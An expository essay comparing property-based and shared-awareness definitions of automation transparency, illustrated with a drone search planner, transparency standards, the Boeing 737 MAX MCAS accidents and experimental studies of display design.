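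Some dependencies are "hard", meaning the activity cannot proceed unless the parties manage them, while others are "soft", meaning they are optional but offer a way to do the activity better. The planner's need for the boundaries of each sector is a hard dependency. A witness's report that the hikers were heading for the river is a soft one, because the planner could work without it but the search would go better with it. A designer who works only from a list of what the system must have will tend to leave out the soft dependencies.

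Johnson and colleagues derive three requirements for the joint system. Applied to the drones, they come to this:

- Observability: the operator can see drone 2's charge and current task, and the planner can register which drone the operator is controlling.
- Predictability: the operator can anticipate when the planner will recall a drone, and the planner can rely on the operator to answer a request within a usual time.
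- Directability: the operator can send drone 2 back to its sector, and the planner can ask the operator to check an image.

The property definition covers observability and predictability, but only on the operator's side. Directability is separate, since an operator might understand the recall completely but be unable to stop it. Coactive design is therefore broader than transparency. But shared intent requires at least some directability, because without it the planner cannot register a change in the operator's aims.

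The idea of joint activity comes from Herbert Clark, who studies language. In a joint activity, what each party does depends on what the other does, over a sustained series of actions. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, use the example of two pianists playing a duet, who have to agree on the piece and keep adjusting to each other's tempo and volume. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, extend Clark's account to teams, where joint activity depends on members being able to predict one another's attitudes and actions.

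For Clark, none of this is possible without common ground, which *Common ground* describes as the information people think they share. This requires more than having the same information. The operator may have seen drone 2 turn back, and the planner has a record of recalling it, so both have the same information. But if the planner has no sign that the operator noticed, it may keep repeating the alert. The operator may also not know whether the planner is waiting for a decision about the unsearched ground.

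Taken strictly, common ground leads to an infinite regress, because each party must have the fact, have the information that the other has it, have the information that the other has *that* information, and so on. People avoid the regress by relying on evidence available to both. They nod or say "yeah", and go on once they have understood each other well enough for their purpose. An acknowledgement button can provide such evidence for the drone team. When the operator presses it, the planner gets evidence that the operator has seen the message, and the operator knows that the planner has that evidence.

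Koschmann questions this foundation. In a commentary on research into mutual awareness at work, he argues that Clark's model does not adequately explain how meaning emerges step by step for the people involved. If he is right, describing what operator and machine have in common at one moment could leave out how their understanding developed, which would be a reason to examine the exchange as well as its result.

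### Whether a machine has anything to share

The main objection to the shared-awareness definition is that awareness and intent belong to minds, and a route planner has no mind. It stores a number for drone 2's charge without being aware of anything, and it ranks routes without wanting the hikers found. If so, a person and a planner cannot share awareness or intent in the ordinary sense, and the definition describes something that never happens.

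Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, report a version of this objection from the trust researcher John Lee and his co-author See. Lee and See argue that automation has no intentionality, so people who call it benevolent are describing its designer. The objection counts heavily against some of Lyons and Havig's suggestions. For example, they propose that a robot could express guilt to signify that it is aware of having violated a person's wishes. If the robot has no such awareness, the expression misinforms the operator.

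Barnes and colleagues raise the more practical difficulty that people and agents reason differently. People use emotion, imagery and rules of thumb to make decisions, while agents use formal representations such as if–then rules and probabilities. Agents also lack a theory of mind, the ability to infer what someone else is thinking, so they have trouble anticipating what information a person will need. A robot told to put down a glass of water may follow the words literally and put it on the floor, or drop it, whereas a person would look for a table.

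The reply is to define the terms by function. Shared awareness then requires only that the machine's stored information and the operator's beliefs match where the task needs them to, and shared intent requires only that the machine select actions compatible with the operator's goals. Barnes and colleagues themselves define a shared mental model this way, as the overlapping knowledge of each other's roles that human and agent need to work together, and they allow each to keep specialised knowledge. Lyons and colleagues point out that sharing everything would be inefficient and would remove the reason for having separate team members.

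Software can already infer goals in this functional sense. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes a person's decisions and estimates which outcomes the person values. If the operator keeps sending drones along the river, the planner could raise the priority of the riverbank. Lyons and colleagues note that most of this research assumes preferences stay fixed and the program receives the decisions only afterwards, neither of which holds during a mission. They describe a newer algorithm that tracks changing preferences in real time.

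They also describe a case in which a partial match was enough. In a cooperative video game, one player draws a fortress's fire while the other shoots at it. Agents that had taught themselves the game spun their ships as they flew, for no reason a person could see. Human partners could still cooperate with them, because the spinning did not affect the plan.

The functional reply works for transparency about tasks, because we can check whether the planner has the operator's priorities by changing them and seeing whether the routes change. It doesn't support claims that a machine cares about its operator or feels guilty. It also doesn't guarantee that the operator and the planner have the same information on points nobody thought to include. For example, a planner told to finish sector 2 no matter what might sacrifice a drone, which the operator never intended.

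### Teammate or tool

Lyons and Havig saw the key change in their field as the robot becoming "a partner not a thing, tool, or vehicle." This way of thinking about automation is still disputed.

Lyons and colleagues argue for machine teammates by comparing an autopilot with an autonomous wingman, a drone that flies beside a crewed fighter. A pilot can set an autopilot much as one selects a floor in a lift, because its behaviour is predictable and easy to verify. The wingman chooses its own actions, and the pilot's life may depend on them. A pilot who doesn't believe the wingman will help when needed will spend the mission checking and second-guessing it. Lyons and colleagues think people can avoid this by drawing on the social habits they evolved for cooperating with each other. They list five requirements for a human-autonomy team: agency in the machine, communication, a way to convey intent,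 shared mental models and interdependence.

Their evidence is suggestive. When asked about a technology they considered intelligent, about a third of workers described it as a teammate, but this doesn't show whether seeing it that way improves their work. In another study, students had a lower workload and thought better of the collaboration when a robotic wingman's messages emphasised benevolent intentions. Because the wording of the messages produced these effects, it might produce them even if the wingman did not deserve the pilot's confidence.

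A third study put a software agent into one of the three roles in a simulated drone crew. These crews performed as well as all-human crews of novices, but worse than crews with an expert member. Their members also volunteered less information to one another. This is a weakness because shared awareness depends on members sending information before anyone asks for it, as good human teams do.

On the other side, Barnes and colleagues think human teams should be treated as no more than a metaphor for work with agents, because humans and agents process information so differently. Midwood (2026), in *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation*, takes a position between these views. He uses the language of teaming but argues that capability alone does not make a machine a teammate. It also needs, among other things, clear roles, common ground,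 and the ability to predict and take direction from its partners. He prefers to describe AI components by observable attributes, such as what information they can access and what authority they have, to avoid implying that they are equivalent to human teammates.

Midwood's proposed cockpit illustrates this. One component estimates the pilot's fatigue and workload from physiological data, which is close to Lyons's human state model, but by default it is not authorised to command anything. A separate flight-management system makes recommendations and acts only within limits that people have authorised beforehand. The pilot keeps command of the mission. Midwood says the design still needs validation in simulation, training and realistic operations.

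Mazzola and colleagues warn that encouraging people to treat machines socially is dangerous. People readily attribute thoughts and intentions to robots, which can make cooperation easier but also leads them to overestimate what robots can do. A robot that responds skilfully to people without revealing how it works encourages blind trust. Its explanations are also likely to fail if they aren't suited to the listener.

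Much of this dispute is about how to present the machine. Both sides want it to have correct information about the operator's aims, behave predictably and make clear who is responsible for what. They differ more over whether a social manner improves people's coordination with the machine more than it encourages them to trust it too much. The shared-awareness definition does not depend on the answer. A drone-planning system could satisfy that definition with a list of the operator's priorities, a plain statement of who is covering each sector and an acknowledgement button, without having a face or voice or being presented as a teammate.

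## Choosing a definition and writing requirements from it

The two definitions often give the same answer. If drone 2 turns back while the screen shows nothing and the operator doesn't know why, the system isn't transparent under either. The answers differ when the display is good but the understanding is poor, or the reverse. In the four cases below, transparency under the shared-awareness definition is an exchange, judged by the understanding it produces.

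| Case | Property definition | Shared-awareness definition |
|---|---|---|
| A complete display that nobody reads | Transparent | Not transparent |
| A bare display whose operator understands the planner from training | Not transparent | Satisfied on the operator's side |
| A display that serves an expert and defeats a novice | Depends on which operators the specification names | Transparent with the expert, not with the novice |
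| An operator who wrongly believes the planner shares their goal | Transparent if the display makes the planner's real goal clear | Not transparent |

### The unread display

The screen shows the full reason for drone 2's recall, but the operator is steering drone 3 past a power line and never looks. The most serious objection to the property definition is that the system meets its specification even though the operator doesn't know why drone 2 was recalled. After an accident, the supplier could argue that the screen had shown the reason.

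How much the complaint counts depends on why nobody read the message. If an operator handling three drones has no time to read sixty words, the display also fails to meet the property definition, provided that workload was in the specification. If the operator had left the desk, redesigning the display would not help. If the search organisation gave one operator six drones instead of three, the staffing is at fault. The result under the shared-awareness definition is the same in all three cases, so the assessor has to find the cause some other way.

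The missing information may also belong somewhere other than the screen. According to the National Academies committee, some researchers think people in demanding military settings are too overloaded to evaluate an AI system during a mission, so they must learn about it beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in debriefings. Others expect live displays to become more important as systems learn and change. The committee wants researchers to settle this disagreement separately for each class of operation.

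### Understanding without a display

Now suppose the screen shows only the drones' positions, but the crew has worked with the planner for a year. They know it recalls any drone that would otherwise land with less than 5% charge, so they can explain a recall at once. Under Chen's definition, this interface has little transparency. That judgment seems too harsh for a system that works, and an extra panel might only slow the crew down.

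But the crew's understanding applies only to the software they trained on. If an update raised the reserve to 15%, they would keep explaining recalls confidently and wrongly, and nothing on the screen would correct them. The National Academies committee expects training to become a less dependable way to keep people's mental models (their internal pictures of how a system works) accurate, because AI systems can change after the training ends. Training can replace a display when the rule is fixed and the crew is stable. Otherwise, an assessor who passes the system because its crew understands it has to repeat the assessment after every update and every new hire.

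### One display, two operators

A row of coloured panels may be clear to an expert and meaningless to a novice. The property definition treats transparency as a disposition, so nobody can judge whether the panels are transparent until someone specifies the operators. A supplier could specify operators so skilled that almost any display would pass, so the buyer should specify them instead and include the least experienced people it expects to put on duty.

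Under the shared-awareness definition, the same system can be transparent to one shift and not to the next. That helps a supervisor decide who may work alone, but it doesn't help a buyer compare two products. Writers of standards generally accept that the audience matters. *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, compared seven standards, guidelines and laws and found that all of them call for transparency suited to particular groups, though many describe the groups only vaguely. Guidance from Danish Standards has separate headings for novices and experts.

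### The goal that only seems shared

The operator wants sector 2 searched first because the hikers were last seen there. The planner minimises the total time needed to search every sector. It starts with sector 2 because that sector is nearest, but the operator assumes it has the same priority. The screen shows the planner's goal accurately, and most operators could explain that goal if asked, but this one has not noticed that it differs from their own.

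The property definition is weakest in this case. The planner has no information about the hikers, so even a perfect display of its goal cannot show the operator that there is a conflict. The operator may notice the mistake only when the planner moves a drone out of sector 2 before the search there is done.

The shared-awareness definition leads to the right verdict, but an assessor could easily miss it. Until their goals diverge, the operator and the planner behave as if they shared one, and the operator would sincerely report that they do. The assessor therefore has to compare the planner's stored priorities with the operator's own. Lyons and Havig similarly warn that people infer intent from robots' displays of emotion, and that designers who overlook this may leave users with the wrong idea of what the system is for. Here, a cheerful message such as "Searching as you wanted!" would strengthen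 the operator's mistaken belief that the planner shares their goal.

### When "transparency improves awareness" cannot be false

If transparency means the understanding an operator ends up with, the claim that transparency improves awareness is true by definition. No experiment could provide evidence against it, because an operator who didn't understand the system despite an excellent display would not have had transparency.

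The argument is sound, but it applies only when transparency means the final state. It doesn't apply to Lyons and Havig's "method", because a method can fail, or to transparency understood as an exchange. Even someone who prefers to define transparency as the final state can test other claims, such as whether crews with more shared awareness find hikers sooner, or whether an acknowledgement button increases that awareness.

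A milder version of the problem affects the property definition. If a display counts as transparent only when suitable operators would understand the agent from it, then transparent displays help suitable operators understand the agent by definition. Experimenters actually test a claim about content that could be false, for example that adding the reason for a reroute helps more operators explain it. Researchers can avoid this circularity under either definition by describing what they changed on the screen.

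### Keeping the word for the property

One compromise is to reserve "transparency" for the property and give the outcome another name. The National Academies committee does this by defining transparency as a quality of the system and treating situation awareness and mental models as things that transparency affects. It also divides transparency into display transparency, which is a real-time view of what the system is doing, and explainability, which provides the reasons for what the system did after the fact. The committee expects decisions under time pressure to depend mainly on the display, because explanations take time to absorb and mostly improve the operator's mental model for later.

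If the two definitions have separate names, an assessor can report that the display is transparent but awareness is low, and then look for the cause in workload or training.

The risk of the compromise is that the contract will require transparency but not situation awareness, and the buyer will get only a good display. Situation awareness is also too narrow a name for the outcome, because it covers only the operator. In the case of the mistaken goal, the planner lacks information too. The committee lists the value of making the human teammate transparent to the AI system as an open research question. The drone planner's specification has to be written before that question is answered, so it needs a separate requirement for what the planner must register about the operator's aims.

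With that addition, the compromise is the best basis for a specification because it makes each party's obligation clear and requires an informed operator, not just a good display.

### Paired requirements for the drone planner

The figures in these requirements are invented. In a real contract they should come from an analysis of how quickly a misunderstanding could cause harm.

| | Property requirement | Shared-awareness requirement |
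|---|---|---|
| Wording | Within two seconds of rerouting a drone, the interface shall show the new route, the condition that triggered the change and the ground left unsearched, using the values on which the planner acted. Nine in ten licensed operators with two days' training, supervising three simulated drones, shall give the correct reason within ten seconds of seeing the message. | Within one minute of any reroute during a search, the operator on duty shall know why the drone left and who will cover its ground, and the planner's stored priorities shall match the operator's. When the operator changes a priority, the planner shall replan within 15 seconds or report that it cannot. |
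| Evidence | A simulator trial before delivery, and a check that changing the trigger changes the displayed reason | Checks during exercises with the crews who will do the work, repeated after changes to the software or staffing |
| Answerable | The supplier | The supplier together with the search organisation, which trains and staffs |

The supplier can meet the property requirement alone, because the contract fixes the operators' training and workload. But the supplier cannot guarantee the shared-awareness requirement, because the search organisation decides which operators are on duty, how many drones they supervise and whether they enter their priorities.

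When the parties share responsibility, each is tempted to blame the other, so the contract should divide it as far as possible. The supplier can take sole responsibility for whether the planner accepts a new priority and acts on it, which can be tested without a real crew. The search organisation can take responsibility for keeping training and workload within the limits used in the simulator trial.

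If a crew then fails the shared-awareness check, the two parties can retest the same people in the simulator under the original conditions. If the crew passes there, it probably had too much to do in the field. If it fails again, the training or the display is the more likely cause, and testing a second crew with the full two days' training can help show which. For a failure on the planner's side, the parties need to check instead whether anyone entered the priority and what the software did with it.

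The parties need some such procedure because the operator is the easiest person to blame. Endsley testified to the US House of Representatives that blaming pilots for aviation accidents has a long history and does nothing to fix the underlying problems. She argued that accidents often result from designs that ignore what operators can and cannot do. Requiring shared awareness without also requiring specific properties of the system would make that habit worse, because the supplier could blame every failure on an inattentive operator.

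### Which definition official texts use

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, is the official text that comes closest to a ready-made requirement for transparency as a property of the system. IEEE, an engineering association, approved it on 8 December 2021, published it on 4 March 2022 and lists it as active.

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which defined transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour and "in a form meaningful to the stakeholder". An assessor determines whether the system demonstrably has a required feature, so the draft tests for a property of the system, even though "transfer" suggests a process.

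The draft names five groups of stakeholders: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each has its own scale from 0 to 5. For users of robots, the levels are as follows:

- Level 1 is a user manual.
- Level 2 is an interactive visualisation of how the robot behaves.
- Level 3 is a function that answers "why did you just do that?"
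- Level 4 is a function that answers "what would you do if...?"

The draft does not define level 5 for users. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* indicates that the published standard kept the five groups and five levels.

The drone planner with the bare screen would reach level 1 if it came with a suitable manual, since the standard counts documentation as well as the interface. A planner with a good "why" function would reach level 3 even if nobody ever used it. Novice and veteran drone operators also fall into the same group, users.

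Winfield and colleagues consider it misleading to say only that a system is "compliant", because a system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group. A buyer should ask for the level in each group. They recommend choosing these levels through an ethical risk assessment, which they illustrate with a fictional hospital vacuum cleaner. Its specification omits the "why" function because the robot has few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds. The drone planner's specification should include that function because the planner weighs several goals.

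They also report that it was sometimes unclear what a group wanted transparency for, which made it difficult for the drafters to decide what to require. The drafters debated whether a raw log is enough or whether the system should put events in context, which helps the reader but adds an interpretation that may be wrong.

The IEEE (2021) standard is of little use for shared awareness because its definition covers information that flows from the system to people, not from the operator to the system. It also excludes the transparency of one system to another, which would matter if the drone planner had to coordinate with another agency's planner.

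The international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopt the property definition. Their *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (ISO/IEC 12792), published in November 2025, describes transparency as "the property of a system that stakeholders receive relevant information about the system". It refers readers to ISO/IEC 22989, their 2022 standard on AI terminology. The wording is slightly odd, because whether people receive information depends on more than the system. The definition also doesn't require them to understand the information, so the unread message about drone 2 would arguably meet it. AI Standards Hub's *Towards transparent and explainable AI* records a stricter definition, proposed by a workshop held to inform ISO/IEC's work. It calls for information that is "accessible and understandable", among other qualities. A display that novices can't understand would not meet this definition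 if novices were among its stakeholders.

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach but states what the transparency is for. In the text adopted in 2024, Article 13 requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, such as the search organisation. The supplier must also provide instructions that deployers can understand. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This division of duties resembles the one in the paired requirements, but neither article requires proof that a particular operator understood a particular output. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

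All these texts tend to treat transparency as a property of the system, but a supplier who meets one text's requirements may not meet another's. Genovesi and colleagues compared seven documents, including the AI Act and ISO/IEC 22989, and found that no two had fully compatible conceptions of transparency. The Act also leaves concrete technical measures to standards. A contract should therefore name the text it relies on, with its date, and add its own requirement for what operators must understand.

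### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX shows what can happen when operators know nothing about a function that can overrule them. Skraaning and colleagues recount how Boeing, competing with the Airbus A320neo, gave the 737 larger engines. The engines did not fit under the wing, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher, which made pilots more likely to raise the nose too steeply during take-off and risk a stall. To make the MAX handle like earlier 737s, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor indicated too steep an angle during manual flight, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down.

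On two flights, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS although the angle of attack was normal. A Lion Air flight from Jakarta crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 (Daniels, 2020, *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents*).

Boeing had deliberately hidden MCAS from pilots. Skraaning and colleagues cite emails proposing its removal from the flight crew operations manual and the training material, to which the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, agreed. Boeing had wrongly presumed that MCAS was fail-safe and would never need a pilot to intervene. It also had a commercial reason, since emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact", according to the minutes of a Boeing meeting. The designers had considered a light to warn of an MCAS failure,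 but they came to treat MCAS as part of an existing system and merged the light with that system's failure indicator.

MCAS fails the property definition because the cockpit gave pilots no way to work out what MCAS was for, when it was active or what it was doing. An assessor could have established this before the aircraft entered service, without testing any pilots. The proposed light would not have been enough, because it would have indicated a failure, not the ordinary activation of MCAS.

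Under the shared-awareness definition, the failure was on both sides. The pilots did not know what was moving the stabiliser, and MCAS was acting on a false angle-of-attack reading. MCAS was pushing the nose down while the pilots were trying to keep it up.

The definitions differ on what would have fixed this. Boeing could have described MCAS in the manual, trained pilots on it and added a clear message whenever it acted, such as "MCAS lowering nose: angle too steep". The system could then have met the property definition, and pilots would have known that MCAS was lowering the nose. But the message would have repeated the sensor's error, and a pilot who believed it might have thought the aircraft was about to stall. Shared awareness also requires the machine to have correct information, so it would have required a way to catch the bad reading as well. Skraaning and colleagues suggest that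 even a hidden MCAS might have been safe with changes that included acting only when several sensors agreed.

A message about MCAS might not have saved either flight. The pilots' confusion began before MCAS activated, and the cockpit added to their difficulty by overloading them and obscuring problems. Still, *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency*, a later journal article on the same case, describes the accidents as "a catastrophic failure of automation transparency", which fits either definition.

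Airlines train pilots and staff flights, so they would normally share responsibility for what pilots understand, but they could not train pilots on a function that Boeing had left out of the manual. A supplier has to disclose what its system does before it can ask anyone else to share responsibility for the outcome. The drone contract should therefore apply the property requirement to every function that can change a drone's path, and should not let the supplier decide which of those functions operators need to know about.

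### Conditions that favour each definition

The property definition is better for anyone who must evaluate a system before it has a crew, as buyers and certifiers usually must, and for suppliers whose customers train their staff in different ways. Researchers comparing displays need it to avoid the circularity problem. It is also adequate for automation that has a fixed goal and needs no information from the operator, because shared intent then adds little.

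The shared-awareness definition is more useful to an organisation that already runs the system and knows who is on duty. It matters more when the automation chooses between competing goals, or when the operator's aims can change during the task. Both are true of the drone planner. A search organisation should therefore use the property requirement when buying the planner, then work with the supplier to meet the shared-awareness requirement in its own operations.

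Automation that rarely acts but can do great harm is harder to handle. Its operators need to understand it when it acts, but they hardly ever interact with it, so they have little chance to develop shared awareness. For a function like MCAS, the understanding has to come from the display, the manual and simulator practice.

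## Designing displays and exchanges under each definition

To meet the property requirement for the drone planner, the supplier has to decide what the screen shows. To meet the shared-awareness requirement, the supplier and the search organisation have to decide what the crew and planner should exchange before, during and after a flight. The drone screen and exchange below are illustrations with invented figures.

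### Designing the display

Design should start with the operator's decisions, because a designer who starts with the data the software can supply will be tempted to display all of it. In *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, Holder, Huang and colleagues recommend observing and talking to users where they work, and reading their manuals and training material. If nobody uses such a system yet, designers can study the closest existing work, which for the planner might be flying search drones by hand. Holder and colleagues warn that asking people where they want help from AI is of limited value unless they understand what it can do. Designers also need to learn about practical limits, such as gloves that make a touchscreen hard to use.

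When the planner recalls drone 2, the operator must decide whether to let the recall stand, who should search the rest of the sector, and whether to send the drone out again with a fresh battery.

Next, the designer lists the information that each decision needs. For the first one, the operator needs to know that the battery is low and that the planner allowed for the wind, which may since have dropped. The designer then checks that the software can supply each item. Holder and colleagues describe how Holder and Wang did this for an explainable AI application in cybersecurity. They mapped the data the software would need, its assessments and predictions, and the uncertainty in each, then used the map to examine how a person would need to work with this information. Sometimes the check rules out a type of software. Holder and colleagues say that AI that gives no access to its assumptions is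 inappropriate for users who must justify its recommendations to others, even if it is more efficient.

Sorting the list by SAT level helps reveal gaps, such as a decision for which the operator would get a prediction but no reason. In *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships*, Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2022) applied the levels to a US Air Force system for defending against small drones. Rules of engagement determine what the operator may do to each drone. The display would show which actions are currently authorised and prohibited at level 1, the rule behind each at level 2, and how those permissions will change as the drone moves at level 3. The existing system did not explain why an action was unavailable. It could also act on its own under certain conditions, which could confuse operators who did not know them.

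The designer then decides where each item goes. The primary display, which the operator watches during the task, should hold whatever the operator needs while there is still time to act. Everything else can go in a log or in a panel the operator can open. The sensory channel also matters, since Li and colleagues note that visual signals can be ineffective in cluttered spaces, while sounds may be lost in noisy ones or irritate people. They also advise against mixing immediate actions, short-term plans and long-term goals in one cue. The drone example therefore shows the unsearched ground as shading on the map, not as another line in the recall message.

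Finally, the designer removes any item the operator doesn't need for a decision. One test is to ask whether the operator would act differently if the item's value changed. The voltage of each battery cell fails this test, as do the routes the planner rejected. But an item can pass and still not improve performance. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), some participants saw how confident the automation was in each piece of advice. They relied on the advice less when the automation's confidence was low, but performed no better overall than participants without this information. If an item's usefulness is in doubt, the designer therefore needs to compare operators' performance with and without it.

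For drone 2's recall, the procedure gives the following:

| Decision | Information needed | SAT level | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the recall stand? | Drone 2 is flying home with 22% charge | 1 | Message beside the drone |
| | It has too little charge to finish and return against the wind | 2 | Same message |
| | It should land with 5–9% charge | 3 | Same message |
| Who searches the rest of the sector? | Which third of the sector will go unsearched | 3 | Shading on the map |
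| | Drones 1 and 3 have 64% and 48% charge | 1 | Beside each drone |
| Should drone 2 go out again? | It should land in six minutes | 3 | Message beside the drone |

The message beside drone 2 could read, "Returning with 22% charge. Can't finish and get home against wind. Lands in 6 min with 5–9%." The operator can read this in a few seconds, and can see the unsearched ground without reading anything.

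This procedure typically fails by overloading operators. Almost any item could matter in some emergency, so designers find it easier to add panels than to remove them, and operators stop reading. Signs of this include operators dismissing messages faster than anyone could read them, radioing colleagues for facts already on the screen, and approving recalls whose displayed reason is obviously wrong. A supplier can test for the last sign in a simulator by displaying a strong headwind as the reason for a recall on a calm day and counting how many operators object.

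### Designing the exchange

*Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems* describes improving information transfer as a relatively narrow problem compared with working together effectively on complex tasks that need human judgment. A designer who adopts the shared-awareness definition takes on more of that wider problem, and most of the preparation happens before take-off.

The crew and the planner first need compatible goals and a division of labour. The operator enters that the hikers were last seen in sector 2 and that drone 2 is to search it. The planner then shows the order in which it will cover the sectors if a drone drops out, so that the operator can spot a mismatch. The crew and the planner also settle who reassigns unsearched ground. Holder and colleagues recommend assigning each task to the human, the machine or both, and working out how the assignment changes with circumstances. They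 stress that both sides must be able to recognise a transfer of control and have enough warning and background information to prepare for it.

During the flight, the operator must be able to redirect the planner and ask it questions, such as why drone 2 is leaving or what would happen if it stayed. The designer also has to decide what the planner reports unprompted and what it reports only when asked. Holder and colleagues note that agents are currently worse than people at recognising when someone needs information they haven't requested. A short, fixed list of events that the planner always reports, such as a drone leaving its sector, is therefore safer than relying on the software to infer what the operator needs.

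The planner should also report what it has stored about the operator, including their priorities and the jobs it has assigned to them. A message such as "Sector 2 first, operator reassigns unsearched ground" lets the operator check both for mistakes, whereas "Priorities received" gives them nothing to check.

Afterwards, the crew reviews the flight, focusing on points where they and the planner disagreed. Holder and colleagues ask whether a system lets either side explain a disagreement so that the explanation can inform later cases. They add that the product's designers have to hear what users learn for the product to improve.

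Drone 2's recall might then go as follows:

| When | What the planner sends | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Before take-off | Sector 2 gets cover first if a drone drops out. The operator reassigns unsearched ground. | Checks both entries and confirms them |
| At the recall | Drone 2 is returning, with a third of sector 2 unsearched. Drone 3 could take over in four minutes. | Asks what would happen if drone 2 stayed |
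| Ten seconds later | Drone 2 would land with less than the 5% reserve. | Accepts the recall and sends drone 3 |
| After the change | Drone 3 is moving to sector 2. The operator will arrange cover for sector 3. | Corrects the second entry, having expected the planner to do this |
| After landing | A record of the recall, the question and the correction | Agrees with the crew that the planner will reassign ground in future unless the operator objects |

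The correction is the main benefit of the exchange. With only the display from the previous procedure, the operator could have understood the recall perfectly while sector 3 went without cover.

One typical failure is false agreement, in which a busy operator confirms the planner's entries without reading them and the planner records an agreement that doesn't exist. Signs include suspiciously quick confirmations and a crew that never corrects an entry over many flights. Asking the operator to state the priorities from memory will show whether the agreement is real.

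The other typical failure is interruption. Each question or request for confirmation takes the operator away from another task. Signs of this include operators leaving tasks half finished, missing things on the video feeds or muting the alerts. Interruptions also cause false agreement, because people who have to confirm everything learn to press the button automatically. So the planner should request confirmation only when a mismatch could do harm before the next review.

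### Miller's dilemma and displaced transparency

Organisations often introduce automation so that one person can do more in the same time. If that person attends to everything an agent does, and to its reasons, they use up the attention that the automation was supposed to save. But if they ignore the agent, they lose track of it. The human factors researcher Christopher Miller set out this dilemma. It affects both procedures because a recall message and a request for confirmation both tend to arrive when the operator is busy. Sometimes no message can get through, for example because an enemy is jamming communications.

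Miller's answer, which he calls displaced transparency, is to move much of the information to quieter periods before or after the task. He illustrates it with a reconnaissance mission. The plan is for the aircraft to fly towards an area for an hour, search it for another hour, then stay to monitor a target if it has found one and leave if it hasn't. Forty-five minutes into the mission, a supervisor with no radio contact still knows roughly where the aircraft is, why it is flying to the area and what it will do next. The plan alone has given the supervisor information at all three SAT levels. If contact is possible, messages can be short, because "target found" is enough to tell the supervisor that the aircraft will stay after the search to monitor the target.

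If the supervisor's expectations already match the agent's plan, the agent only has to explain departures from them. For example, a drone crew could learn in a briefing that the planner allows for wind and recalls any drone that would otherwise land with less than 5% charge. During the flight, "Drone 2 returning, battery" might then be enough. If a supervisor misses the report of a target and asks why the aircraft is staying, the agent can tell from the question which fact the supervisor is missing.

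The weakness is that events may not follow the plan, and if the aircraft changes course and cannot report it, the supervisor will have a clear but wrong picture. Miller acknowledges this and presents the benefits for people working with machines as predictions that still need testing. Some of his support comes from research on people, including a meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli of 46 samples and 2,136 participants, which found that debriefs improved effectiveness by about 25% on average compared with control groups. That is encouraging for reviews after a flight, but people in a debrief can explain themselves and change their habits, while an automated planner can do so only if someone has built in that ability.

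Barber and colleagues turned the idea into a design scheme. Users train once, then repeat a cycle of briefing, task and review. Training explains what the system is for. Briefings cover how it will approach the coming task, the methods it uses and how the conditions affect it. Reviews go back over what it did at particular moments, so that users can correct their understanding of it. Barber and colleagues expect users to need less information on the screen as they gain experience. The scheme is consistent with Li and colleagues' suggestion that agents give reasons and predictions during planning but only brief cues during execution, particularly when time is short.

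For this to work, the training has to show how the system really performs. Holder and colleagues report that trainers often use data perfected for a demonstration, which shows what the system does especially well. The researchers recommend using real data from the place where people will use the system, and giving trainees some experience of its failures. A drone crew should therefore see flights on which the planner's battery estimates were wrong.

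Barber and colleagues propose an experiment with six groups to test whether transparency outside the task helps, and at which stage. One group would receive transparency information in training, briefing, task and review, another would receive it at none of these stages, and each of the other four would miss it at one stage. They have published the design but no results. They foresee difficulty in removing some information about the task, because it is indispensable and the task itself would be harder without it. They think information about how the system's algorithms work would be easier to add or remove.

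The design could also underestimate the effects of training and briefings. If both teach the same thing, omitting either might make little difference, even though omitting both would do harm. Including a group that received neither but still had transparency during the task would reveal this.

### Letting operators choose

Displaced transparency reduces how much the screen has to show during the task. The designer can fix the remaining amount, the operator can choose it, or software can adjust it.

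Operators know how busy they are, which is one reason to let them choose. In their study of adaptable transparency, Tatasciore and colleagues also thought that people who had asked for information would examine it more thoroughly, and so would be better at spotting bad advice.

They tested this with a simulation in which students chose one of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 150 missions. The best choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle. The importance of each factor varied between missions, and conditions such as rain could affect the scores. Software recommended a vehicle and was right 80% of the time. At low transparency, the screen showed how heavily the software weighted each factor. At high transparency, it also showed which vehicle the software rated better on each factor, with bar graphs showing how it calculated the scores. If the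 software had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol was missing from the graph, so a careful student could catch the mistake.

In the first experiment, 73 students completed 100 missions in which low and high transparency alternated at random, and 50 in which they chose the level after a six-second preview. They chose high transparency on 39% of those 50 missions, and 12 students never chose it. They tended to choose it for missions they had rated as more difficult. A larger financial penalty for mistakes did not significantly change their choices.

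Students accepted 91% of the correct recommendations when they could choose the transparency level, 92% when it was fixed at high, and 88% when it was fixed at low. But when they could choose, they were not significantly better at rejecting incorrect recommendations, or at telling good advice from bad overall. Both choice and fixed high transparency made them more inclined to agree with the software than fixed low transparency did. They also reported a higher workload when they had to choose.

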